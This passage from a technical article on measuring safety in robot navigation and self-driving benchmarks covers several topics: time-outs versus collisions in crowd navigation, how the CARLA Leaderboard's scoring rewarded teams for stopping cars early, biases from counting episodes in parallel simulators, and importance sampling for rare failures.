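The real training process is more complicated. PPO adds an estimate of future reward when an episode times out, which offsets part of the penalty. TASC discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step, at 60 steps per second, so a reward loses 26% of its value if it comes a second later. This also favors hurrying. Ignoring the smaller rewards along the way, a success delayed by one second is worth 37 points instead of 50, while going at once with a 10% risk of collision is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 50, or 40 points. By this calculation, the robot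 should go at once even if waiting one second would remove the risk.

Malmir and colleagues think the low time-out rate and the high collision rate most plausibly have the same causes: the time-out penalty, an extra reward for forward motion, and simulated pedestrians who walk into a stopped robot. They did not retrain the policy with a different time-out penalty, so the penalty's share of the effect is unknown. They ruled out two other explanations for the low time-out rate. Policies retrained without the time-to-contact feature also timed out in fewer than 1.5% of episodes, and the rate did not rise when they switched off the part of the network that ignores less relevant pedestrians.

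Malmir and colleagues argue that a temporary stop is the safer failure around real people. They therefore attribute the low time-out rate to their reward and simulator, and advise against using it as a target for deployment.

### Stopping made collisions more frequent

An obvious remedy is to stop the robot whenever a collision seems near. Malmir and colleagues estimated the time to contact by dividing the gap between the robot and a pedestrian by the speed at which the gap was shrinking. They then added a rule that held the robot's forward speed at zero while the smallest such time was below a threshold. With ten pedestrians, they found:

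| Robot stops if contact is less than | Success | Pedestrian collision | Time-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stopping rule | 78.8% | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 s away | 79.8% | 16.4% | 0.5% |
| 1.0 s away | 76.0% | 19.8% | 0.9% |
| 1.5 s away | 68.0% | 25.2% | 4.1% |
| 2.0 s away | 52.9% | 30.9% | 14.0% |

The shortest threshold helps slightly. The longest raises collisions from 17.4% to 30.9% and time-outs from 0.4% to 14.0%. A longer time limit could not reverse this result. Even if none of the episodes that timed out with the rule had later ended in a collision, the collision rate would still be 30.9%. Without the rule, it would be at most 17.8%, even if every time-out had become a collision.

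Collisions rise because the simulated people walk into the stopped robot. The robot stops when a pedestrian approaching at one metre per second is two metres away. The rule then keeps it there while the pedestrian comes closer, even when driving on would have taken it out of the way. Waiting probably also adds to the risk because a robot that spends longer in the crowd meets more people.

Many of the original policy's collisions follow the same pattern. With ten pedestrians, the pedestrian was approaching faster than the robot in 78% of collisions, and the robot was within the pedestrian's field of view in 94%. In 38%, the robot was moving at less than 0.2 metres per second.

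The violation rate therefore depends on how a violation is defined. If a tester counted only collisions in which the robot was moving at 0.2 metres per second or more, TASC's rate with ten pedestrians would be 10.8% instead of 17.4%. This narrower definition separates the robot's driving from the pedestrians' behaviour, but it would leave out collisions with a robot that had stopped in pedestrians' way. A tester who logs the speeds of the robot and the pedestrian at each contact can report both the total rate and the split by robot speed.

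### The simulated people are part of the test

In the TASC simulator, pedestrians respond to the robot only when it is within two metres and inside a 200-degree arc in front of them. They steer around it but do not slow down. Most real people would probably stop or step aside before walking into a stationary robot, so the 30.9% may greatly overstate the danger of stopping. Malmir and colleagues acknowledge that their collision rate depends on both the policy and how weakly the simulated pedestrians yield.

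People who always yield cause the opposite problem. SARL had no collisions when Zhu and colleagues let the pedestrians react, but it collided in 71% of episodes when they did not. Yao and colleagues found a similar effect of the people used in training:

| People in training | Collisions when people avoid the robot | Collisions when people ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the robot | 0.9% | 49.5% |
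| Ignore the robot | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The first policy would have seemed very safe if Yao and colleagues had tested it only with people like those it had trained with. In *SoNIC*, they make the robot invisible to pedestrians so that it cannot exploit people's willingness to move aside. Real crowds contain people who move aside and people who don't, such as a pedestrian looking at a phone, so a tester should run simulations with the robot visible and with it invisible, and report the results separately.

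Trials with real people can check the simulator, but they are usually too few to measure a collision rate. Zhu and colleagues ran HiCrowd 20 times in a busy science museum, with a supervisor holding the robot's handle, and observed no collisions or freezing. That result gives an upper bound of 14% on the collision rate at 95% confidence. TASC has not yet been tested with real pedestrians; in its hardware test, a physical robot drove among five virtual pedestrians.

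### Why parallel simulators can favour short episodes

Malmir and colleagues ran 10,000 copies of the simulator for 20.8 seconds, just past the time limit, and counted only the first episode in each copy. This avoided an error that is easy to make with parallel simulators. Simulators usually start a new episode as soon as one ends, so if the tester stops them all at a fixed time and counts every finished episode, short episodes are over-represented.

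Suppose half of a robot's episodes end in a collision after 5 seconds and the other half time out after 20 seconds. A tester runs 1,600 simulators for 20 seconds. Of the first 1,600 episodes, 800 end in a collision at 5 seconds and 800 time out at 20 seconds. The 800 simulators that had a collision start new episodes immediately, and 400 of these end in a collision at 10 seconds. Another 200 collisions follow at 15 seconds and 100 at 20 seconds.

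| Episodes counted | Collisions | Time-outs | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in each simulator | 800 | 800 | 50% |
| All that finished | 1,500 | 800 | 65% |

The second method leaves out 700 episodes that were still running at 20 seconds, all of which would have timed out. Running the simulators longer reduces the error, because the unfinished episodes become a smaller share of the total. After 200 seconds, the estimate would be about 52%.

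The error is even larger if the tester stops after a fixed number of finished episodes. In this example, the first 1,000 episodes to finish are all collisions. Running more simulators would not help. A confidence interval would not reveal the problem either, because it assumes that every episode had the same chance of being counted.

For TASC, counting every episode would have made the robot seem to freeze less often. Its successful episodes last about nine seconds on average, so most simulators would have started a second episode with too little time left for that episode to time out. These extra episodes would have increased the total without adding time-outs.

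The direction of the error depends on which outcomes come early. If a robot usually reaches its goal quickly and collides only after wandering for a long time, counting every finished episode understates the collision rate. Counting a fixed number of episodes from each simulator and letting all of them finish avoids the error whichever outcome tends to come first.

### MODSRL in fixed and random scenes

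Malmir and colleagues also quote time-out rates for MODSRL, an earlier crowd-navigation method from which they adapted part of TASC's network. The MODSRL study used a 25-second limit and tested the method in a fixed environment and a random one.

| Method and scene | 10 pedestrians | 15 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| MODSRL, fixed | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| MODSRL, random | 12.8% | 38.2% |
| TASC, random start and goal | 0.4% | not tested |

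With ten pedestrians, MODSRL's time-out rate is eight times as high in random scenes as in fixed ones. Someone who saw only the fixed scenes would conclude that MODSRL rarely freezes.

The figures do not show that TASC is better than MODSRL at avoiding freezing, because the two were tested under different conditions. In MODSRL's simulation, pedestrians respond to the robot only when they are in danger, the robot travels farther, and the room has no walls. Malmir and colleagues warn against reading their comparison as a ranking.

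### Measuring immobility directly

Freezing can be entirely absent from the time-out rate if something else ends the episode first. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) studied simulated robots that follow spoken-style directions through buildings, such as "go downstairs and stop by the kitchen table". An episode ends when the robot decides to stop or after 500 actions. Pham and colleagues call an episode immobile if the robot moves less than half a metre overall during any 40 consecutive actions.

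They also built a *collision guard*, which checks each forward step before the robot takes it. The guard blocks a step if the depth cameras show an obstacle too close ahead, or if the robot has already got stuck at the same place and heading. It then turns the robot towards the nearest clear direction, takes one step and returns control to the policy. Pham and colleagues compared five policies with and without the guard on the same 1,839 episodes:

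| Policy | Immobile: without → with guard | Time-out: without → with guard | Success: without → with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 29.0% → 15.3% | 0.1% → 0.1% | 50.5% → 57.4% |
| ETPNav | 33.0% → 16.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 41.5% → 52.2% |
| OmniNav | 13.2% → 12.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 31.4% → 60.7% |
| StreamVLN | 54.6% → 10.1% | 52.9% → 1.1% | 27.7% → 50.1% |
| CMA | 67.8% → 22.5% | 62.8% → 11.1% | 12.1% → 24.7% |

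The time-out rate is a good guide to immobility for StreamVLN and CMA, but it is useless for ETPNav, which gets stuck in a third of its episodes and never times out. ETPNav can make only a limited number of decisions, and it uses them all in 41.2% of episodes run without the guard. OmniNav stops after 25 decisions without progress. Both endings come before the 500-action limit, so a tester who wants to count unfinished episodes has to log these endings as well as time-outs.

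Pham and colleagues chose their measure of immobility carefully. The guard prevents a robot from repeatedly pushing against the same obstacle, so turning it on would automatically improve a count of repeated pushes. But a robot can still fail the immobility test with the guard on, for example by turning back and forth in a corner.

Immobility also depends on how the simulator handles contact. In the results above, obstacles block the robot. Under the more common setting, the robot slides along them, and ETP-R1 without the guard is immobile in only 3.1% of episodes. Collisions still happen, but sliding hides their consequences. Across the six policies that Pham and colleagues tested with sliding, the share of successful episodes with at least one collision ranged from 38.5% to 56.8%.

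With blocking on, the guard reduces the number of steps with a collision by 62% to 98%, while TASC's two-second stopping rule made collisions more frequent. The guard moves the robot away from the obstacle, whereas the stopping rule leaves it in place. The buildings also contain no moving people, who could walk into a robot while it waits for a clear path.

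## The CARLA driving benchmark: a score that can reward stopping early

Driving benchmarks often rank cars by a single score for progress and safety, so collisions and unfinished routes affect the same number. CARLA is an open-source simulator of city driving. Its Leaderboard publicly ranks self-driving programs, which teams submit and the organisers run on secret routes. Until March 2025, the scoring formula gave many programs more points for parking partway along a route than for finishing it.

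### How a route ends

Each route is one episode. The car receives a list of positions to follow and meets staged traffic situations on the way, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. The 20 public validation routes average 12.39 km, with around 100 staged situations on each (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024, *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*).

The simulator records collisions, red lights and other broken rules as *infractions*, and the car drives on after each one. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* lists a separate group of events that end the route:

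- the car strays more than 30 metres from the route
- the car takes no action for 180 simulated seconds ("agent blocked")
- the route takes too long ("route timeout")
- the software fails or loses its connection

None of these events carries a penalty of its own. The car keeps the score it has earned so far.

The rules also include a "scenario timeout". If a staged situation holds the car up for four minutes, the simulator clears the way, applies a penalty and lets the car continue, whereas the route timeout ends the episode.

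A tester who uses the total infraction count in CARLA's results file may count a time-out as a violation, because the file groups its lists of route timeouts and blocked cars with those for collisions. In CARLA's example, `num_infractions` is 2 for a car that runs a red light and then strays from its route. A separate `status` field gives the reason the route ended.

Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) observe in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* that many blocked cars and scenario timeouts result directly from an earlier collision. A tester should therefore check the infraction lists for collisions before treating a blocked car as a harmless time-out.

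### The driving score

For each route, the Leaderboard calculates

driving score = percentage of the route completed × infraction penalty

In version 2.0, the penalty starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a factor below 1. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* already used this formula with fewer types of infraction. The current rules, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, replace the product with

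penalty = 1/(1 + Σ coefficient × number of infractions)

where the sum runs over the types of infraction.

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | Penalty in 2.1 after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
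| Scenario timeout | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Driving too slowly also adds a penalty of up to one factor of 0.7, or a coefficient of 0.4, each time the car completes a quarter of the route. Distance driven off the road doesn't count as progress.

A single infraction lowers the score by almost the same amount in both versions, but repeated infractions lower it less in version 2.1. After five vehicle collisions, the penalty multiplier is 0.6⁵, or 0.08, in version 2.0 and 0.22 in version 2.1.

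### Why stopping halfway can score more than finishing

Suppose a car hits other vehicles at random, at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, on a route of L kilometres. It stops after completing a fraction x of the route. Under version 2.0, each collision removes 40% of the score, so the average penalty shrinks at a rate of 0.4λ per kilometre. The expected driving score is

100 × x × exp(−0.4 × λ × L × x)

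The first x raises the score as the car drives farther, and the exponential term lowers it for the collisions expected over that distance. With 0.5 collisions per kilometre on a 10 km route, a car that stops halfway scores 18.4 on average, compared with 13.5 for a car that finishes.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping point, x = 1/(0.4λL). In kilometres this is 2.5/λ, which does not depend on the length of the route. Stopping early therefore raises the score whenever the car would have more than 2.5 collisions on the full route. In the example it would have five, so the best place to stop is halfway.

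Stopping early has the same effect as shortening the horizon, but here the developer of the car makes the choice instead of the tester.

### What entrants did in 2024

At least two leading teams in the 2024 CARLA challenge stopped their cars on purpose and published the details. Zimmerlin and colleagues entered TransFuser++ (TF++), a network that drives from camera and laser-scanner data. They estimated that each kilometre multiplied its penalty factor by 0.43, which made 1.18 km the best stopping distance on test routes averaging 10.3 km. Because their inputs were estimates, they set the car's target speed to zero after 1.5 km.

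Their formula applies the penalty to the average number of infractions, which overstates the expected loss when the actual number varies by chance. If all the infractions were vehicle collisions, the formula in the previous section would give a best distance of about 1.5 km, the figure they used.

They also ran the network on the public validation routes with and without the stopping rule:

| TF++ | Route completed | Average penalty | Driving score |
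|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps driving | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Stops early | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |

The score rises more than fivefold although the network drives no better. With the validation town withheld from training, stopping early raised the score from 1.08 to 3.73. In an earlier challenge report by Zimmerlin and colleagues, stopping after 1 km raised the score from 0.70 to 4.81.

The other team won the challenge's sensor track with a camera-only car. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CarLLaVA*, tried four stopping distances on the official test server:

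| Stopping distance | Official score |
|---|---|
| 1,300 m | 3.93 |
| 1,800 m | 4.49 |
| 2,100 m | 6.87 |
| 2,400 m | 6.35 |

They later submitted each of the last two settings three times. The averages were 5.87 and 5.80, with standard deviations above 0.8, so the data don't show which distance is better. The winning score of 6.87 was about a point above the average for the same setting. TF++ scored 5.18 on that track, and Zimmerlin and colleagues saw identical submissions differ by more than a point, so chance could account for much of the winning margin.

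Renz and colleagues had the car stop only when its steering was nearly straight, because other vehicles might hit a car parked in the middle of a junction. The benchmark ends a blocked car's route after three minutes, so it covers only a short part of the danger a parked car would create on a real road. A car that stops before finishing the first quarter of the route also never reaches a speed check.

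Zimmerlin and colleagues note that every good submission completed at most 18.1% of its routes, and infer that all of them stopped early, explicitly or implicitly. Low completion alone is weak evidence of a deliberate stop, because UniAD, another driving network, had no stopping rule yet completed only 1.4% of the validation routes.

### The organisers' revision

CARLA responded with version 2.1, which took effect in March 2025. In the announcement, CARLA acknowledged that participants had learned to stop partway, which it said goes against the spirit of the leaderboard. The routes and traffic situations stayed the same, but CARLA advises against comparing scores between versions.

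In the example with 0.5 collisions per kilometre, the new formula gives an average of 21.8 points for stopping halfway and 25.7 for finishing. Finishing also scores higher on average at any other constant collision rate. Only the sum in the new penalty's denominator is linear, although CARLA describes the penalty itself as linear. Each further infraction lowers the score by a smaller percentage than the one before, so a tenth vehicle collision lowers it by about 9%, compared with 40% under the old rule.

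For a car that crashes often, completing the second half of the route adds very little to the score. At 1.65 vehicle collisions per kilometre on a 10 km route, a car that stops halfway scores 8.2 and one that finishes scores 8.4.

Under the revision, a car that keeps track of its own collisions can still raise its expected score by stopping early. Suppose the car in the example reaches the halfway point without a collision. If it stops, it keeps 50 points. If it drives on, it can expect 2.5 collisions and an average final score of 43.6. A car that has already crashed several times has less to lose and should continue. Only 8% of cars with this collision rate reach halfway without a collision, so if only those cars stopped there, the average score would rise only slightly, from 25.7 to 26.2. Under version 2.0, a car's record did not affect whether it should stop, because each further collision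 removed the same share of its remaining score.

Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different correction, the *normalised driving score*. It multiplies route completion by the penalty per kilometre instead of the penalty for the whole drive, so at a constant infraction rate the score grows in proportion to distance. On this measure, TF++ scored 4.94 when it kept driving and 2.27 when it stopped early, which reverses the ranking in the table above.

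### Infractions per route, per kilometre and in one score

The same runs can look quite different depending on the unit. The table uses the hypothetical car with 0.5 vehicle collisions per kilometre on a 10 km route.

| What the car does | Collisions per route | Collisions per km | Driving score, 2.0 | Driving score, 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes | 5 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 25.7 |
| Stops halfway | 2.5 | 0.5 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
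| Never moves | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

A car that stops early has fewer collisions per route, although its driving is no safer. Its collisions per kilometre stay the same because the number of collisions and the distance driven fall together. If the car never moves, the rate per kilometre is zero divided by zero, which is undefined and shows that the test contains no driving.

The rate per kilometre also gives a confidence bound that better reflects how much evidence the test provides. Suppose a car completes all 20 validation routes, 247.6 km in total, without an infraction. By the zero-violation formula, its violation rate is below 13.9% per route at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the distance gives the matching bound per kilometre, about 0.012 infractions. If the car instead parks after 1 km of each route, the bound per route is still 13.9%, but the bound per kilometre rises to 0.15 because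 the car has driven less than a tenth of the distance. Claims about real roads, where fatal crashes are far rarer, need far more distance.

If infractions arrive independently at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of at least one in d kilometres is 1 − exp(−λd), and a tester can use this formula to convert between the two rates. At 0.5 infractions per kilometre, the probability is 91.8% after 5 km and 99.3% after 10 km. On long routes, the violation rate per route therefore barely distinguishes one bad driver from another, because nearly every route contains a violation.

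The conversion fails when infractions cluster. If every route is 10 km long, and one in ten has 50 collisions while the others have none, the average is still 0.5 collisions per kilometre, but only 10% of routes have a collision. The driving score under version 2.0 would be about 90 instead of 13.5. The rate per kilometre is also misleading if a car parks just before the hardest part of the route. A tester can check for this by comparing cars over the same stretch of road.

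Published results show how the measures can disagree. Koran and colleagues added a collision-warning module to TF++ and tested it on the validation routes under version 2.1. Wizwand's *Autonomous Driving on CARLA Town 13 Leaderboard 2.1 (val)*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists these figures, which match the relative improvements in their paper:

| | Distance driven | Collisions per km | Driving score |
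|---|---|---|---|
| TF++ | 97.94 km | 1.647 | 4.44 |
| TF++ with warning module | 104.29 km | 1.609 | 5.07 |

Multiplying the first two columns gives about 161 collisions without the module and 168 with it. The car with the module has more collisions per route, fewer per kilometre and a higher score. If both cars had the same true rate per kilometre and their collisions were independent, a per-kilometre gap at least this large would occur over 80% of the time. The 14% rise in the driving score is therefore not evidence that the module reduced collisions per kilometre.

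### What a single score is good for

Separate columns for progress and safety often don't give a public ranking a clear order. If one car finishes more routes and another has fewer collisions, ranking them requires deciding how much progress offsets a collision. The driving score applies the same trade-off, set in advance, to every entrant. It gives partial credit for partial progress and a larger penalty for hitting a pedestrian than for missing a stop sign, whereas CORE-RL's combined failure rate treats every failed episode alike. A car that never moves scores zero, even if its safety record is perfect.

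The same score can result from very different driving. In both versions, a car that completes its route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, and so does a car that drives half the route without an infraction and then stops. Version 2.1 also penalizes hitting one pedestrian as much as running four stop signs. These weightings may be acceptable in a competition, but a safety case needs a separate count of pedestrian collisions.

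The published averages can't be used to reconstruct the score, because CARLA multiplies completion by the penalty on each route and then averages the results. That average generally differs from the product of average completion and average penalty. For TF++ without early stopping, multiplying 68.5% completion by an average penalty of 0.04 gives 2.7 points, but the actual score was 0.96.

### Unfinished routes in newer benchmarks

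Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark built on CARLA, avoids most of the incentive to stop early by using 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one critical situation. Stopping early would improve a car's score only if its expected number of vehicle collisions over that distance exceeded 2.5. The driving score still uses multiplicative penalties, and the list of penalty factors in *SafeDrive* (2026) includes none for blocked cars, route deviations or route timeouts.

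Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes on which the car reaches its destination in time without an infraction. Every unfinished route counts as a failure, so stopping early cannot raise the rate. TF++ succeeded on 67.3% of these routes, but like other success rates, this figure does not separate time-outs from crashes among the failures.

The time limit and the treatment of slow driving also affect scores on this benchmark. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that researchers use two versions of the Bench2Drive rules. One includes a penalty for slow driving in the score. The other relaxes the route's time limit and reports speed separately. The same model, Hydra-NeXt, scores 65.89 under the first version and 73.86 under the second. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains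 that the separate speed measure, Efficiency, compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic at 20 points along the route.

Longer benchmarks score driving in several ways. Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of 1 to 2 km, keeps the multiplicative score, but *BLUE* (2026) describes separate figures for route completion and infractions that help identify the cause of a low score. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses the normalised driving score on the long validation routes, because the ordinary score can fall as a car completes more of the route. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark of dangerous traffic situations, uses the Leaderboard 2.1 formula. *PlanRL* (2026) reports collisions and red-light violations per kilometre as well as the success rate and driving score.

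Testers also have to decide whether to include unfinished routes in the average score. *WZPlanner* (2026), which tests driving through roadworks on 228 scheduled routes per method, includes the penalised score of every route that ended in a blocked car, a deviation or a collision. Excluding those routes would remove many of the worst drives and make the planner look better than it is.

*DriveHierarchy* (2026) comes closest to reporting time-outs separately. Its score multiplies route progress, safety and efficiency, so the reason for a poor result may not be clear from the score alone. But the evaluator also saves the three parts separately, along with the list of events, the distance travelled and how each run ended. A tester can use such a log to calculate infractions per route and per kilometre, and to count the cars that stopped without a crash.

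## Driving and walking agents that fail too rarely for random episodes

Fatal crashes are so rare per mile that testers can hardly measure their rate by driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would need to cover 275 million miles without a death, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. This is the rule of three with miles in place of episodes. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

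At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, according to Paddock, quoted in Automotive Fleet. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had reached 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* says that 50 million of those miles came after the end of March, so the fleet probably passed 275 million in July.

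Those miles don't complete RAND's test, because they include at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. If the tester counts deaths regardless of fault, one death raises the requirement to 435 million miles.

The rates of more frequent outcomes can be estimated sooner. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. That implies about three such crashes, compared with the 58 expected from a human benchmark.

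Road testing also takes too long to inform the decision about whether to release the cars, as Kalra and Paddock pointed out. Simulation avoids that delay, but it still requires a very large number of random episodes when failures are rare. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) calculate in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that estimating a failure rate of one in a billion to within 10% takes about 100 billion random episodes.

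### A predictor trained on weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) focused their test episodes on the starting conditions most likely to end in a violation. They trained five agents for each of two tasks. In Driving, the agent steers a car around a track in a racing simulator. The starting condition is the shape of the track, and hitting a wall is a violation. In Humanoid, the agent keeps a simulated human body standing. The starting condition is the body's initial pose, and a violation occurs when the head drops below 0.7 metres.

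The median Driving agent crashed once in about 1,000 random episodes, and the median Humanoid agent fell once in about 110,000. Training each Humanoid agent took fewer than 300,000 episodes, yet testing the median one on 300,000 random episodes would still have a 6.5% chance of showing no falls.

Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict the probability of a violation from an episode's starting condition. The network needed many examples of violations, but 300,000 episodes with the finished Humanoid agent would supply about three. Earlier versions of the agent fell far more often, so the researchers used existing records from its training, taking the last 200,000 episodes for Humanoid and the last 150,000 for Driving. They also gave the network the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, so that it could distinguish violations caused by a difficult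 starting condition from those caused by a clumsy agent.

This works only if the weaker agents fail from much the same starting conditions as the finished one. The method uses only the ratios of the predicted probabilities between poses, so predictions that are all ten times too high give the same result.

### Searching for a failure

The simplest use of the predictor is to find a single violation. The tester draws 1,000 random tracks, or 10,000 random poses, and runs an episode only from the one with the highest predicted probability of a violation. If the episode ends without one, the tester draws a new batch.

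| Median episodes until the first violation | Random starts | Starts chosen with the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

For Humanoid, the search took six minutes instead of 77 hours. Even with the 70 minutes needed to train the predictor, it was about 61 times faster.

Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starts from which the agent had failed during training. The median Humanoid agent then needed 10,000 episodes to produce a failure, a large improvement for very little work. But one of the five agents had learned to handle all of those starting poses and still fell from others, so a developer who tested it only on its old failures would have missed the remaining ones.

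### Finding a failure does not give its rate

The search made the median Humanoid agent fall in about 3% of episodes, but the agent's violation rate is 0.0009%. The 3% applies to poses picked as the worst of 10,000. To calculate a violation rate from it, the tester has to know how often such poses occur and how often the agent falls from all the others. A search that finds no falls doesn't give an upper bound on the violation rate either, because it may have missed the poses that cause falls.

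Another search method, *adaptive stress testing*, uses a learning algorithm to look for the most probable sequence of disturbances, such as gusts of wind, that makes the system fail. Lipkis and Agogino warn in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that readers can mistake the probability of that one sequence for the overall risk of failure. Suppose a coin toss decides the direction of the wind at each of 20 steps, so each sequence has a probability of about one in a million. If half of all sequences end in a crash, the crash rate is 50%, but the most probable crash sequence still has a probability of about one in a million. The failures that adaptive stress testing finds also tend to be small variations of one another.

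*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two separate tests for the independent assessment of self-driving cars. One is a competency test modelled on a driving licence exam, and the other estimates the crash rate in simulated traffic. *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied both to Autoware, an open-source driving program. Autoware passed 6 of 14 competencies. When a pedestrian or cyclist crossed the road away from a crosswalk, it had a collision in 78.8% of cases. Its estimated crash rate in ordinary traffic was about three per 1,000 miles. The 78.8% figure can't be converted into a crash rate for ordinary traffic because the testers chose those cases to be demanding.

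### Importance sampling: a worked example

Importance sampling does produce a rate, because the tester weights each result to correct for the extra difficult episodes:

weight = how often the condition occurs / how often the tester runs it

The estimated violation rate is the sum of the weights of the episodes with a violation, divided by the total number of episodes.

Suppose one start in 100 is hard and leads to a violation 10% of the time, while the other 99 each lead to one only once in 100,000 episodes. The overall violation rate is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or 0.101%. With random starts, about 99% of the episodes begin from conditions that almost never lead to a violation.

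Now suppose the tester draws hard starts half of the time. Each hard episode gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each easy one a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. In 3,800 episodes, about 1,900 are hard, and 190 of those have a violation. The estimate is 190 × 0.02/3,800, or 0.100%. This is slightly too low because it leaves out violations from easy starts, which would appear in only about one 3,800-episode test in 50.

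The last column gives the number of episodes needed for a standard error of 10% of the true rate.

| Share of hard starts in the test | Weight of a hard episode | Weight of an easy episode | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (random) | 1 | 1 | 98,900 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 1.1 | 10,800 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 1.98 | 3,800 |
| 90% | 0.011 | 9.9 | 10,600 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 99 | 97,000 |

Drawing hard starts half of the time cuts the number of episodes needed about 26-fold, but drawing them 99% of the time saves almost no episodes. Each of the few easy episodes then has a weight of 99, so a single violation among them would throw the estimate far off.

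### Why the best rule uses a square root

Let p(x) be the natural probability of start x, q(x) the probability with which the tester draws it, and f(x) the probability that it leads to a violation. The weight is p(x)/q(x). The variance of the estimate depends on the choice of q only through the sum

Σ p(x)² × f(x)/q(x)

Making this sum as small as possible, while the q(x) still add up to 1, gives

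q(x) proportional to p(x) × √f(x)

In the example, hard starts get 0.01 × √0.1 and easy starts get 0.99 × √0.00001. These are almost equal, so an even split works best.

Drawing each start in proportion to its share of all violations, p(x) × f(x), gives exactly the same variance in the sum above as random starts, provided every start has some chance of a violation. In the example, 99% of violations come from hard starts, so this rule leads to the last row of the table. The square-root rule favors dangerous starts more than random sampling does, but less than sampling in proportion to p(x) × f(x).

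A tester can apply the rule without listing every possible start. Uesato and colleagues draw a start at random and keep it with probability √f(x), using the predicted value of f(x). They keep 10% of starting poses with a predicted 1% chance of a fall, and 1% of those with a predicted 0.01% chance. Discarding a pose takes almost no compute, because the predictor runs much faster than an episode.

They then counted the episodes each method needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of repeated tests:

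| | Random starts | Importance sampling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 | about 15-fold |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

These savings are far smaller than the 198-fold and 3,100-fold reductions in the search. A search can stop at the first weakness it finds, but an estimate has to include all of them in the right proportions.

The comparison also leaves out the episodes used to train the predictor, because the developer had already run them. An outside tester without those records might have to run new ones. Adding 200,000 episodes to the 15,000 for Humanoid would reduce the saving from 34-fold to about 2.4-fold, and for Driving the predictor would need more episodes than the random test. Training the predictor could still be worthwhile if the tester had many agents to compare. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the Humanoid agent, random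 testing had found no falls in 36 of them by the end of the evaluation, so it couldn't rank those 36. Importance sampling chose a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

### When the predictor misses a kind of failure

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average as long as every start that can lead to a violation has some chance of being drawn, but the estimate from a single test can still be badly wrong.

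Suppose one start in 1,000 in the worked example contains a fault that always causes a violation, and the predictor counts these starts as easy. The true violation rate is now 0.201%, about twice the earlier rate. The tester runs 1,000 episodes, half of them from hard starts. There is a 60% chance that none of the 500 easy episodes includes the fault. In that case, the tester sees about 50 violations, all from hard starts, and estimates a rate of 0.10%. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.07% to 0.13%, which looks precise but is well below the true rate.

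The interval is narrow because it is calculated from the spread of the results, and the violations that would have widened it never appeared. Lipkis and Agogino note that importance sampling tends to underestimate the failure rate for this reason.

A safer calculation bounds the violation rates of the hard and easy groups separately. With 50 violations in 500 hard episodes, none in 500 easy ones, and the 5% risk of error divided between the groups, the Clopper–Pearson limits add up to an overall violation rate of at most 0.86%. An ordinary test of 1,000 random episodes would have two violations on average, which would give an upper bound of 0.63%. So if a tester does not trust the predictor, importance sampling gives no better a bound than random episodes, and in this case it gives a worse one. Nearly all of the 0.86% comes from the easy starts, and only more easy episodes can lower it.

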